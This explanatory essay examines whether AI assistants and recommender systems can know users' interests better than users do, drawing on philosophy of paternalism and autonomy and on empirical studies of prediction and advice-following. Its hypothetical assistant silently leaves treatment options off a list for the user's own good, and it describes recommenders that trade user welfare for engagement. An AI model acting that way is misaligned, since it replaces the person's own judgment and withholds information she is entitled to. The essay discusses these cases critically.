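# Autonomy and automated decision-making: systems that claim to know a person's interests better than the person does

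## What is being claimed, and what is at stake?

Many computer systems now act on an estimate of what is good for their users. A recommender system uses predictions about a person to rank or select options for them, such as films on a streaming service. An AI assistant is a conversational system that advises a person or carries out tasks for them. People often follow these systems' recommendations, and some companies that build them promise that the systems will come to know their users deeply. Long before computers, philosophers asked when someone may act on a judgment about another person's good, and whether a person who always defers to another still governs their own life.

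A hypothetical user, Ruth, asks an AI assistant about 100 significant choices over a year, including whether to take a job in another city, whether to have knee surgery or try physiotherapy first, and whether to leave her partner. The assistant has access to her messages, calendar, bank records and health data. It recommends an option each time, and although she is free to refuse, she follows all 100 recommendations. For Ruth the assistant is an always-followed system, meaning one whose recommendations a person may refuse but in practice never does. She may have thought every choice through and agreed, or she may have stopped thinking around the tenth; the count alone does not show which. If she stopped thinking, she is deferring, which means acting on another's judgment instead of forming her own.

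### Advising, selecting and acting

A system can advise a person, select which options the person sees, or decide and act for the person. A satnav advises when it proposes a route and leaves the driver to steer. A job site selects when it shows an applicant twenty vacancies out of several thousand. A shopping assistant decides and acts when it reorders groceries that are running low.

The boundaries of paternalism are loose. Gerald Dworkin, a philosopher who has written on the subject since the 1970s, discusses several borderline cases in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*. A cafeteria that puts healthy food at eye level changes what students eat without forbidding anything. An employer that enrols staff in a pension plan by default does so before they have considered it, though they can opt out. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein call both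 of these nudges, meaning changes in how options are presented that predictably alter behaviour without removing any option or changing the incentives much. Sunstein also counts a GPS as a nudge.

Ruth's assistant combines the roles. When she asks about her knee, it compares two treatments where a surgeon might have mentioned four, so it has selected before it advises. If it then books the appointment, it has also acted. Her power to refuse differs at each step. She can turn down a recommendation she reads, but she cannot object to an omission she does not know about, and she can undo a booking only if she notices it in time.

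### Preferences, interests and paternalism

A person's preferences are what they choose or say they would choose, while their interests are what is good for them. The two can differ. For example, Ruth may want a job in another city but be worse off if she takes it. Dworkin's entry ties interests to the things that make a person's life go better, particularly their physical and psychological condition.

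How to weigh those things against one another is a matter of dispute. Economists and AI researchers commonly represent well-being as a utility function, a single number that rises as a life goes better. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, object that this puts every part of a life on one scale and treats any part as open to trade against any other. They build instead on the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach. Write *x* for a person's resources, *c* for personal characteristics such as health, and *s* for the conditions of the surrounding society. A way of using the resources, *f*, turns them into a list of things the person actually does and is:

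*b* = *f*(*x*; *s*, *c*)

The person's freedom, *Q*, is the set of lists *b* within reach. The same two-storey house that gives an older adult safe shelter while her legs are strong may no longer do so when they weaken. Because *b* is a list and not a sum, more money does not automatically make up for fewer friends. An assistant that gives each of Ruth's options a single score therefore relies on an assumption about how much salary is worth how much friendship, and she may never see that the assumption was made.

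Acting on such a judgment without the person's agreement is usually called paternalism. On Dworkin's analysis, an act is paternalistic when it interferes with someone's liberty or autonomy, without their consent, and only because the actor believes it will promote their welfare or good. Ruth's assistant does not obviously meet these conditions when it gives advice she asked for, but it comes much closer when it leaves two treatments off the list for her own peace of mind. Other philosophers widen the first condition. *Internal and External Paternalism* counts interference with a person's decision-making as well as limits on liberty. In the wide sense that suits this kind of software, paternalism means interfering with a person's judgment, or replacing it with another, for that person's own good.

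A decision is paternalistic only if the motive is the person's own good. Software that screens video interviews makes decisions about job seekers for the employer's purposes, so whatever may be wrong with it is not paternalism. The motive must also belong to someone. Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, argue that AI systems are not moral agents and bear no duties, so the duties fall on the people responsible for the systems, including designers and users.

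Dworkin also separates weak paternalism, which corrects the means a person picks, from strong paternalism, which corrects the person's ends. A weak paternalist will make someone wear a seat belt if that person really cares more about safety than convenience, while a strong paternalist will impose a helmet even on a motorcyclist who sincerely prefers the wind in his hair. Suppose Ruth is considering a new job but wants above all to live near her mother. An assistant that points out how much travel the job involves is helping her with means. If it gives less weight to living near her mother because people with Ruth's profile report more satisfaction after a promotion, it has changed her end.

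### Two accounts of autonomy

Autonomy means governing one's own life by judgments and values one accepts as one's own. Engineers use the word in a weaker sense, for a machine that runs without outside control, such as a robot vacuum cleaner. Laitinen and Sahlgren hold that human autonomy demands more, including weighing reasons and forming a view of what matters. They add that a person who can govern her own life but never does so lacks part of autonomy.

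Philosophers disagree about what makes a judgment or value a person's own. On procedural accounts, which Harry Frankfurt and Gerald Dworkin did most to shape, it depends on the person's attitude towards their own motives. *Frankfurt's Theory*, a course page from Texas A&M University-Corpus Christi, describes Frankfurt's best-known illustration, which compares three drug addicts. The unwilling addict wants the drug but wishes that this desire did not move him. The willing addict wants the drug and wants to go on wanting it; if the craving faded, he would try to get it back. The wanton addict has no view about his craving. On a procedural account, the willing addict's motive is his own in a way that the unwilling addict's is not, because he endorses it.

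Ruth could resemble any of them. She might have reflected on her habit of following the assistant and approved of it because she thinks it serves her well and leaves her time for other things. She might wish she could stop. Or she may never have thought about it. On a procedural account, she is autonomous in the first case, even though what she endorses is obedience.

Relational accounts hold that people become and remain autonomous among other people. Some also define autonomy partly by a person's actual standing. Natalie Stoljar, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Perspectives on Autonomy*, describes Marina Oshana's view that an autonomous person has real power and authority over the choices that shape the direction of her life, and that approving of her situation does not give her that power.

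Frankfurt's and Oshana's accounts differ on the Deferential Wife, an example devised by the philosopher Thomas Hill. She buys the clothes her husband prefers, invites the guests he wants and moves to a new city for his career. She tends not to form interests or values of her own, and when she does she ranks them below his. Andrea Westlund observed that the wife seems wholly unambivalent about all this, so Frankfurt's test appears to count her as autonomous. Under Oshana's condition, her autonomy depends on who in fact directs her life, and that appears to be her husband.

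Ruth is only partly like the wife, who sets her own good below someone else's. Ruth follows the assistant for her own good, and no tradition of servitude taught her to do so. A defender of Ruth could add that she still has the power to decide and could use it again tomorrow. The strength of that defense depends on whether she could still manage the choices alone or has lost the habit after a year of deference. Westlund allows that a person may be freely committed even to subordination, provided the person is answerable to others for the commitment. This suggests testing whether Ruth, if her sister asked why she left her partner, could give reasons she stands behind or could only report what the assistant recommended.

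Manipulation is a further problem for endorsement as a test, as Stoljar describes. A hypnotist could implant both the craving and the victim's approval of it, and the victim would pass. John Christman therefore also asks whether the person would feel alienated from a desire if she reflected on how it came about. This is hard to answer for someone who has talked to the same assistant every day for a year, because the assistant may have helped to form the values by which she now approves of it.

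Examples will probably not settle which account of autonomy is right. Khader (2020), a critic of the relational view, notes that feminist theorists have different intuitions about the same examples. Some consider a victim of racism who joins an anti-racist movement a model of autonomy, while others think that person's autonomy is diminished.

### Mill's argument from knowledge

The classic case for leaving people to run their own lives rests partly on the claim that they know their own lives best. John Stuart Mill, in *On Liberty* (1859), limits this claim to adults of ordinary understanding and to conduct that concerns only themselves. He argues that each person has the greatest stake in his or her own well-being, and that other people's interest in it is trifling by comparison, except where there is a strong personal attachment. Even the most ordinary people have "means of knowledge immeasurably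 surpassing those that can be possessed by any one else" when it comes to their own feelings and circumstances. When society overrules someone, it has to rely on general presumptions, which may be false, and which outsiders are likely to misapply to the individual case even when they are true. Mill concludes that when the public does interfere in personal conduct, it probably does so wrongly.

Mill was thinking of legislators and disapproving neighbours, who had not read a person's messages for ten years or logged her sleep. An assistant with that record may recall Ruth's circumstances better than she does, and can detect that she has regretted each of her last three moves. Mill's complaint that outsiders rely on general presumptions also loses some of its force. But Laitinen and Sahlgren worry that algorithmic decisions may be insensitive to a person who is making something new of her life,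 because they rest on past data and on data about groups. It is also harder for an assistant to record Ruth's feelings than her location.

Some invented figures show how much depends on the premise. Suppose Ruth faces 100 choices with two options each, and she would pick the better option 70 times on her own, while the assistant would pick it 85 times. If their mistakes are independent, they would disagree in about 36 cases, and the assistant would be right in 25 or 26 of those. Unless Ruth can tell when the assistant is wrong, she is more likely to lose than gain each time she overrules it. Mill's reasoning for why the legislator should stand back now implies that Ruth should let the assistant decide.

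In his essay *Paternalism*, written before any such system existed and before his encyclopedia entry, Dworkin finds two arguments in Mill against interference. He holds that the utilitarian one, about consequences, can establish only a presumption against interference, never an absolute ban. Its weakness is that the presumption gives way when somebody demonstrably knows better. The other argument, that choosing has a value of its own, does not depend on who knows more.

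Mill's conclusion, however, was about compulsion. He accepted that others could offer a person advice and even press it on him, so long as "he himself is the final judge". Ruth's assistant doesn't compel her to do anything, so by that standard she has no complaint. But Mill assumed that the final judge would actually consider the decisions, and it is uncertain whether anyone did so during Ruth's year.

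### What companies say they are building

Mark Zuckerberg, chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has made the best-known commercial promise of this kind. In *Personal Superintelligence*, a letter of 30 July 2025, he describes giving everyone a "superintelligence", an AI more capable than people. He writes that the most useful version will be one that "knows us deeply, understands our goals, and can help us achieve them". Glasses that pick up what the wearer sees and hears would supply the context. He also says it will help each user "grow to become the person you aspire to be".

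He says that people should direct the technology towards what they value in their own lives, and he does not claim that Meta or its software knows a person's interests better than the person does. In Dworkin's terms, he offers help with means and leaves the ends alone. The phrase about aspiration makes that position hard to maintain. To help someone become the person she aspires to be, a system has to judge which of her present wants fall short of the aspiration, and when the two conflict it has to favour one of them.

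Zuckerberg returned to the subject on 10 August 2026 in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, which describes an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on the user's relationships, health, career and finances. His own agent plays all three roles. It flags interesting information, gives him feedback as he trains, and plans recipes for him and his daughter and orders the ingredients. He again rejects the idea that experts or an AI should decide what is best for people. He then argues that people will not adopt agents that work against their interests, so if billions of people use and scrutinise such agents, the problem of aligning them with individual interests will have been solved. This argument moves too quickly from preferences to interests. Wide use shows that people want the product. It can also show that the product is good for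 them, but only to the extent that they check, and someone who always defers to the agent checks very little.

Mill's remark about who has a stake in a person's well-being applies here too. PPC Land's *Zuckerberg's 6,500-word AI letter never mentions advertising once* (2026) points out that Meta earned $59.36 billion from advertising in a single quarter. The omission does not prove that Meta's agents will steer anyone towards advertisers, but the letter leaves out the most obvious reason why an adviser's interests and a user's might differ. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, went further in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). He called Meta's path one of "human replacement and disempowerment", while Zuckerberg sees it as empowering.

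### Three separate questions

Ruth's year raises three questions that are easily confused. The first is whether the system's estimate of her interests is better than her own, and in which kinds of choice. The second is whether she still decides, given that she could have refused and never did. The third is whether she is free, which may depend on which of the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's two concepts of liberty one has in mind, freedom from interference or being one's own master. Answering one of these questions does not settle the others. The assistant could be right about her interests every time while she decides nothing. Or she could weigh all 100 recommendations carefully and agree with each, while the company that runs the assistant keeps the power to change its recommendations overnight.

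## Can a system know a person's interests better than the person does?

A system that acts on Ruth's interests has to infer what is good for her from records of what she does. Recommender systems do this in the simplest way, by treating what a person is likely to do as a sign of what she wants. AI assistants have richer information, including what she writes about herself. How well either can judge her interests depends on how accurately it predicts her choices, and on whether a correct prediction of a choice is evidence of what is good for the person choosing.

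### From behaviour to a ranking

For each video it could show, a typical recommender on a video site predicts how likely the person is to click, how many minutes she will watch and how likely she is to press "like". It multiplies each prediction by a weight, which the company sets according to how much it values that behaviour. It then adds the results to get one score per video and lists the videos from highest score to lowest.

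Suppose Ruth opens such a site at eleven at night, and the software has two videos to rank. One shows two celebrities quarrelling and the other shows exercises for a bad knee.

| | Celebrity quarrel | Knee exercises | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a click | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Expected minutes watched | 6 | 3 | 0.2 |
| Chance of a like | 0.05 | 0.15 | 5 |
| Score | 2.05 | 1.55 | |

The quarrel scores 0.60 + 1.20 + 0.25 = 2.05 and comes first. But the next morning Ruth would regret having watched it, and she would be glad to have done the exercises. Even if every prediction in the table were accurate, the ranking would serve her badly, because no row measures regret. The order also depends on the weights. If the company gave a like more than 10 points, the exercises would come first, although nothing about Ruth had changed.

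The company could add a row for regret and give it a negative weight, but it would then have to find out what Ruth regrets, which her clicks do not record. The philosopher Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, notes that recommender systems typically assume that people most prefer the items they are most likely to engage with. This is a version of what economists call revealed preference, the idea that people's choices show what they want.

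### Two selves and one stream of behaviour

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, modeled mathematically what goes wrong when a platform relies on revealed preference. They compare the platform to a party host who sees that a guest has nearly emptied a bowl of potato chips and refills it. The guest may love chips, or may be hoping that someone will take the bowl away. In the model, the platform's only aim is to make its users happy, so its mistakes do not come from a wish to sell advertising.

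The user in the model has two selves. The impulsive self reacts to whatever is on the screen, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. The reflective self decides whether to visit the site at all, and whether to stay whenever an item fails to grip the impulsive self. Four quantities describe a visit:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while it still wants more.
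- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could be doing.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p* is the chance that an item grips the impulsive self, which the authors call "moreishness".

A session has two phases. During the first, the reflective self gets something out of the content. This lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − *W*. Then the reflective self has had enough, but the impulsive self may carry on for another *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average. These bring no value, and each costs *W* in lost time. The expected length of a session, *T*, and its expected benefit, *S*, are therefore:

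*T* = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

*S* = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

If *S* would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both figures are zero. Moreishness lengthens the session and reduces the benefit. Some invented values, with *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, show the effect:

| Content | *p* | *q* | Items per session | Benefit to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0 | 0.80 | 5 | 5 |
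| More compulsive | 0.80 | 0.80 | 9 | 1 |
| Interesting for longer | 0 | 0.89 | 9 | 9 |

A platform that measures only session length sees the same improvement in both cases, from five items to nine, although the user is much better off in one and has lost most of her original benefit in the other. If the compulsive content becomes even more compulsive, sessions reach ten items just as the benefit falls to zero. Past that point the user quits. The platform would see engagement rise steadily and then collapse, a pattern the authors connect with heavy users who suddenly go "cold turkey".

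Moreishness isn't always bad, because gripping content can also be worth more. If the value of an item in the same example rises with moreishness, as *v* = 2 + 0.8*p*, the user does best when *p* is 0.5, where she watches six items and gains 6. Engagement, however, peaks when *p* is about 0.9, where she watches 13 or 14 items and gains nothing. Up to a point the platform helps her by making its content more gripping, but no one can tell from session length alone where that point is.

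A system that worked for the user instead of the platform could still have this problem. Kleinberg and colleagues imagine a browser plugin that re-orders what the platform shows the user, on her behalf. If it learns only from her behaviour, it too will favour whatever holds her attention. The same would be true of an ad-free assistant that Ruth paid for herself, if it learned only from what she did. It would need other evidence, such as her answers when it asked whether she was glad she had stayed.

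The authors cite experiments in which people who gave up social media were no less happy, and some seemed happier, but their model does not measure how often engagement and welfare diverge on real platforms. It also treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's true ones. This assumption is close to the procedural accounts of autonomy, which give priority to the desires a person endorses, and it can be wrong. Someone who plans an evening of serious documentaries and then enjoys a silly film may have learned something about her own preferences.

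### How well do systems predict people?

A well-known early study, *Computer-based personality judgments are more accurate than those made by humans* (Wu Youyou, Michal Kosinski and David Stillwell, 2015), used people's Facebook likes to predict their scores on a 100-item personality questionnaire that 86,220 volunteers had completed. The predictions had a correlation of 0.56 with the scores, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relationship. Judgments by the volunteers' Facebook friends had a correlation of 0.49. According to Stanford News' *New Stanford research finds computers are better judges of personality than friends* (2015), the software needed 10 likes to beat a work colleague, 70 to beat a friend, 150 to beat a family member and 300 to beat a spouse, and an average user had about 227.

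The friends and relatives gave their judgments on a form with only ten items, which may have made them less accurate. More importantly, the volunteers' own answers were the standard of accuracy, so these comparisons could not show that the software knew people better than they knew themselves. The researchers came closer to showing this when they used personality judgments to predict matters such as substance use and physical health. For some outcomes, the software's judgments were better predictors than the volunteers' own scores. A record of behaviour can evidently contain information that a person's self-description leaves out.

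Language models made it possible to simulate a person's answers to almost any question. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 American adults for about two hours each and had a model answer questions as each of them would. Stanford HAI's *AI Agents Simulate 1052 Individuals' Personalities with Impressive Accuracy* reports that, in the original version of the paper, the simulations matched people's answers on the General Social Survey, a widely used survey of American attitudes, 85% as accurately as the people matched their own answers two weeks later.

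That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because simple guessing also does well. In a revised version of the work, which uses the newer model Claude Opus 5.5, guessing the most common answer to each question was right 59.3% of the time. People repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time, so by the same measure the guess was about 75% as accurate as the people themselves. Adding demographic facts such as age and race raised accuracy only to 60.4%. Accuracy reached 69.4% with the interview, and 72.8% with the interview and other survey answers together. The best-informed simulations therefore closed about two-thirds of the gap between guessing the most common answer and matching people's own consistency.

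Park and colleagues also had people play games for real money, such as deciding how much of a sum to share. The extra information did not help here. On a scale from 0 to 1, the best-informed simulations missed people's choices by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone missed by 0.28, and people's own choices two weeks later differed from their first ones by 0.21. The simulations favoured whatever earned the most more than people did. An assistant built this way might predict quite well what Ruth says about generosity but misjudge what she does with her money.

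In a harder test, *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) made "digital twins", language models that answer as particular individuals. They based each twin on a person's replies to more than 500 questions about their personality, abilities and economic preferences. They then asked the people and their twins new questions in 19 studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share an article or apply for a job. Accuracy is 1 minus the average gap between a person's answer and their twin's, as a share of the scale. The correlation measures how well the twins' answers predict who will answer higher or lower than others.

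| What the model had to go on | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of answers about a person brought no statistically significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. They did improve the correlation, which Peng and colleagues explain can happen without a gain in accuracy. If two people rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7, twins that answer 3 and 5 have the order right but are still a point out each time. The main results came from GPT-4.1, and the researchers also tried newer models, including Gemini 3 Pro, but found performance modest at best. The errors were also systematic. Twins rated hiring by algorithm as more acceptable, and targeted advertising as less intrusive,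 than the people they stood for did. An assistant that relied on such a twin would tend to underestimate how much Ruth minds being tracked.

Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, separate knowledge of an individual from knowledge of people in general. They compared people and their digital twins on 12 behavioural experiments, and checked whether the twins could predict who would respond above or below the average for others in the same condition. The median correlation was only 0.028. In an experiment on framing, the effect of wording on people's choices, the twins reproduced a large average effect (0.94 standard deviations, against 0.76 among people), but the correlation for individuals was 0.003. Randomly shuffling the twins' answers among the participants would not have made them noticeably less informative about any one person.

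These predictions came from GPT-4.1-mini, a small model, and a person's single answer in such an experiment partly reflects chance. A second evaluation used newer models and a political topic on which personal information should matter more. Newer models and fuller profiles improved some measures but did not reliably reduce the number of people researchers would have to question.

Park and colleagues got clearly better results. In their revised study, the best-informed simulations agreed with the actual person 73% of the time and with a simulation given no personal information 64% of the time, whereas Peng and colleagues' twins were closer to the generic model than to the person. A newer model and long interviews may explain part of the difference. The questions probably matter too. Park and colleagues suggest that surveys predict attitudes well because their material resembles what the model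 has to predict, while Peng and colleagues tested twins on studies the participants had not seen before. Ruth's assistant should therefore do well on matters like those she has often discussed with it. When she faces a new kind of decision, it may fall back on what people of her age and education tend to say, which is close to the general presumptions Mill complained about.

### Patients who cannot speak for themselves

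In medicine, somebody often has to guess what a patient would want. If Ruth had knee surgery and a complication left her unconscious, the doctors might ask her sister whether Ruth would accept a risky second operation. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, software that would estimate a patient's choice from the preferences of people with similar demographic, clinical and psychological characteristics. Villiger also describes a personalised version, which Brian Earp and colleagues proposed in 2024. It would draw on the patient's own emails, blog and social media posts as well, and would inform the person deciding on the patient's behalf.

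To compare the software with relatives, researchers need people who can still answer for themselves. The researchers can describe an emergency, ask which treatment each person would want, and count how often the relative and the software guess correctly. Ruth's sister may remember a remark that Ruth never wrote down, but she may also confuse Ruth's wishes with her own. Fear of losing Ruth doesn't affect the software's guess, but the software may have little evidence about how Ruth views disability. General studies of prediction do not settle which would be more accurate. Software using Facebook likes judged personality better than family members did, but personal data made digital twins little more accurate on new questions, and questions about a life-threatening emergency are usually new.

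The case for using a predictor is strong when the patient cannot decide for herself. Someone has to guess what she would want, and if the guess is more accurate, she is more likely to get the treatment she would have chosen.

Critics can object that a correct guess is still not the patient's decision. Correctly predicting every citizen's vote would not amount to holding an election, because voting is something people do as well as a preference they hold. But this objection gives little reason to favour relatives over software, because a correct guess by Ruth's sister would not be Ruth's decision either. The sister has a better claim if Ruth chose her for the task, but Ruth could also have chosen the software while she was well.

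Some proposals go beyond unconscious patients. Villiger cites a suggestion that predictors could help identify a patient's best interests, and another that patients who are unsure could consult one. He also quotes Schwan, who thinks a predictor might "help justify overruling a capacitated patient's decision" when that decision conflicts badly enough with the patient's deeper commitments. The objection has force here because the patient is awake and has decided, so the software's estimate would replace an actual decision. The estimate would also have to be a better guide to her commitments than her own word, and the tests of digital twins offer little support for that.

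### When neither option is better

Villiger argues that some important choices have no better option that an assistant could find. The invented comparison of Ruth's success rate with her assistant's depended on the assumption that every choice has one. He sets aside practical failings such as bias and assumes that an AI will draw correct conclusions whenever the relevant data exist, so the limits he describes would remain even if digital twins became far more accurate.

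He begins with what he calls easy choices, in which a person can in principle rank the options. On the standard theory he uses, she chooses rationally by listing the outcomes each option could lead to, multiplying each outcome's value by its probability, adding up the results and taking the option with the highest total. An AI can improve most of these steps. It can find a restaurant she had not heard of, tell her that about 3% of people are allergic to shellfish, or forecast rain more accurately than she can by looking at the sky. It can also save her time. Ruth may reasonably watch a recommended film that is good enough, because looking for a better one would use up the evening. Predicting preferences gets harder as the options become less alike. Her viewing record helps a lot in predicting which of two films she would prefer, but much less in predicting whether she would rather watch a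 film or clean the bathroom.

Hard choices are different. Villiger follows the philosopher Ruth Chang, who holds that two options can be "on a par", meaning that neither is better but they are not equally good either. His example is a choice between becoming a physician, which stands for helping others, and becoming a philosopher, which stands for pursuing truth. If the two careers were exactly equal in value, a slightly higher salary for the physician should settle the matter. For many people it would not, and tossing a coin would seem wrong too.

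Chang's answer is that a person can commit herself to an option. She gives it extra weight by deciding to stand behind what it represents, which creates a new reason. She can also drift, which means choosing without standing behind anything. An assistant can help her commit by asking questions, or by producing a sentence that she recognises as her own reason. But Villiger says that if she takes a career simply because the assistant named it, she has not committed herself to anything. He thinks that language models produce text, which becomes a reason only when a person adopts it.

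An assistant that learns from behaviour will also have trouble detecting a hard choice. Someone who finds tennis and soccer on a par and commits to tennis will keep choosing tennis, as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts instead, she may play tennis one week and soccer the next, as if she did not care. The software records a preference in the first case and indifference in the second, and in both it does not detect that she had to make the choice for herself.

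This argument depends on parity being real, which philosophers dispute. Some hold that hard choices are hard only because people lack information, in which case one option is better and more data could help find it. Others attribute the difficulty to vague language, or to values that cannot be compared. Chang's view fits well with that of London and Heidari, who hold that an AI system meaningfully benefits people by helping them advance their own life plans, and that acting on one's own priorities is often essential to such a plan. If Ruth has not yet decided whether her career or living near her mother comes first, part of what is good for her depends on that decision, which her messages and bank records cannot contain.

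### Choices that change the chooser

Prediction fails for other choices because nobody can know beforehand what an outcome will be like. Villiger takes the idea of a transformative choice from the philosopher L. A. Paul, whose main example is having a child. On Paul's view, a person can learn what being a parent is like only by becoming one, so she cannot assign that outcome a value beforehand. Becoming a parent may also change what she cares about. She may enjoy parties now but later prefer evenings at home. In that case, she is choosing for a later self whose values differ from her current ones.

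The obvious remedy is to ask people who are already parents, and an AI could collect the experiences of thousands of them. Villiger's first objection concerns comparing their utilities with Ruth's. In decision theory, a utility is like a reading on an unlabelled thermometer. A reading of 40 means nothing until one knows two fixed points, such as where water freezes and boils. To use another parent's figure, Ruth would need two outcomes that she and the parent value alike, and Villiger sees no sign that such outcomes exist. Researchers can instead ask parents to rate the experience from 1 to 7, but the steps on that scale may not be equal, people may understand the labels differently, and how much someone likes an experience is only part of its value.

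More personal data would not remove the problem. A predictor might record how often Ruth watches videos of babies and how warmly she writes about her friends' children, but it can't infer from this how she would value parenthood without a generalisation, for example that people who watch many such videos tend to value parenthood more. That generalisation is based on other people's values about parenthood. If the predictor uses only Ruth's past, such as a pattern that she enjoys whatever she has written about warmly, it relies on her values about other things, because she has no experience of parenthood.

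Some developers hope that people could talk to a simulated future self. Villiger considers a digital twin of Ruth that has "become" a parent and could tell her how parenthood changed it. He objects that the twin only imitates someone who has had the experience, and he sees no reason why it would prepare her better than a real parent who used to be much like her.

A defender of prediction could say that if nearly everyone like Ruth who had a child was glad of it, and nearly everyone who did not was sorry, she would be foolish to ignore that. Villiger replies that even perfect forecasts would leave the choice open, because they do not determine how much weight her present values should have against her later ones. That is a question about what she ought to do, which more data on parents' experiences cannot answer. His reply is less convincing when her present and later values agree. If Ruth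 wants a child now and would also be glad of one afterwards, the relative weight of those values makes no difference, and a reliable forecast could fairly count in favour. When they conflict, the forecast still leaves the choice open. Villiger notes that major medical decisions are often transformative, so the same problem may also affect the decision about her knee.

### Which parts of the claim hold up

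The evidence supports a narrower claim than that the assistant knows Ruth's interests. It may well know more than she does about facts relevant to the job in another city, such as rents and travel times. With good data, it can also better estimate probabilities, such as the chance that the employer will cut staff. It can remind her of habits she overlooks, such as regretting a move. It can also make useful guesses about what she values when the question resembles others she has already answered.

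The evidence does not support the claim that the assistant knows what matters to her in an unfamiliar situation, or that her behaviour shows what is good for her. If the job and her present life are on a par, or if the move would change what she values, better prediction will not settle whether she should take the job. The assistant may also learn from choices that its own recommendations have shaped, so if its recommendations increasingly match her choices, that is weak evidence that it understands her.

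Villiger sketches a way for software to recognise at least some hard choices. It could flag a decision when the options represent different kinds of value, when neither is clearly better on what matters, and when the person's past behaviour fits several explanations equally well. For Ruth's job, the assistant would then set out the salary, the travel and her record of regretted moves, and leave the ranking to her.

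## How often do people follow what AI systems advise, and with what results?

Ruth, a fictional person, followed all 100 of her assistant's recommendations. To see how close real people come to that, researchers have asked people weeks later what they did, read people's conversations with chatbots, and given people deliberately wrong advice. These methods measure different things. A conversation shows what someone asked for but rarely what they did next, and a person who follows good advice may have recognised that it was good.

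### What people did with personal advice

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial of personal advice, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. Most picked a problem with their health, career or relationships and discussed it for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time. The researchers varied whether the model's instructions stressed safety, asked for concrete steps or included personal details about the participant. A control group talked to the same model about their hobbies. Two to three weeks later, about 95% of the participants reported whether they had followed the advice.

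In the groups that discussed a personal problem, 75.6% said they had followed the model's advice. In the hobby group, where the model also made suggestions, 59.5% said the same. Giving the model personal details raised the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%, while the other two instructions made no reliable difference. The gain was small, but the model had only some questionnaire answers to work with. Luettgau and colleagues think the effect could be larger for an assistant that remembers hundreds of conversations, as Ruth's does.

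The researchers had a language model rate how consequential and how reversible each main recommendation was, and how long it would take to carry out. Participants followed more than 60% of the recommendations with high or very high stakes. The estimate suggested that people followed advice less often as the stakes rose, but the margin of error included no difference. The severity of the problem had a clearer effect, with people most likely to follow advice on moderately severe problems and least likely on the most severe ones, where 62% still did so. Participants brought their own problems, most of them fairly minor, so the trial provides little evidence of how people treat advice on a decision as grave as surgery.

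All these rates are self-reported, and some participants may have misremembered or said what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. The follow-up also recorded a single yes or no for a conversation that could contain many suggestions, so someone who followed one and ignored nine could truthfully answer yes.

Participants benefited little more from advice about their problems than from a conversation about a hobby. Luettgau and colleagues combined a set of questionnaires into one well-being score. Straight after the conversation, people who had discussed a problem scored lower than those who had discussed a hobby, but the difference had gone by the follow-up. People who said they had followed the advice improved more than those who had not, but this was equally true of hobby advice, so it may only show that motivated people both act on suggestions and feel better. Bad advice does not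 explain the result, since a filter checked each of the model's messages before participants saw it, and only 0.09% were potentially harmful.

The result suggests that people can readily follow a system's advice even when it does them no good. But three weeks is a short time to judge a career decision, and the trial had no group that went without a conversation.

### What people ask a chatbot to decide

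The trial assigned people to ask for advice, whereas *LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Lam and colleagues, 2026) examines records of ordinary use to see what people ask on their own. A person uses a large language model (LLM), the technology behind chatbots, as an oracle when she treats it as an all-knowing authority on a subjective personal question. The researchers distinguish four tasks: understanding oneself or others, judging whether something is right, choosing what to do, and writing to someone. For each task, a user can treat the model as an oracle or make the judgment herself. For example, a person who asks "What should my fitness goals be?" makes the model her decision-maker. If she asks for some approaches to identifying fitness goals, she uses it as a strategist and still has to choose.

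In two public collections of conversations, 44% and 45% of requests to choose an action took the oracle form, asking for a verdict. The share was more than 90% for requests to interpret or judge, such as asking what a text message meant or whether the person was being unreasonable. If an assistant has already told someone like Ruth that her partner's messages are manipulative, that may have settled whether she leaves him well before she asks for a recommendation.

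Cheng and colleagues also asked people to donate the labels from an analysis of their chat histories, and 52 did, covering 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily over that time. Its correlation with the date was 0.80, though this doesn't measure how large the rise was. Requests for decisions and interpretations grew, while requests for options to choose from declined. One of the public collections, covering February 2023 to May 2024, shows a weaker trend in the same direction.

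Most donors misjudged how they used AI. Before they saw the analysis, they ranked their uses of AI, and only 12 of the 52 put their most frequent one first. As a group they ranked decision-making fourth, but it was the most common use. They ranked asking for different perspectives on a judgment second, and it came second to last. Afterwards, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, and 25 said the amount was about right. Nineteen planned to rely on it less as an oracle. One donor wrote, "Am I taking away my own autonomy and giving it to ChatGPT?"

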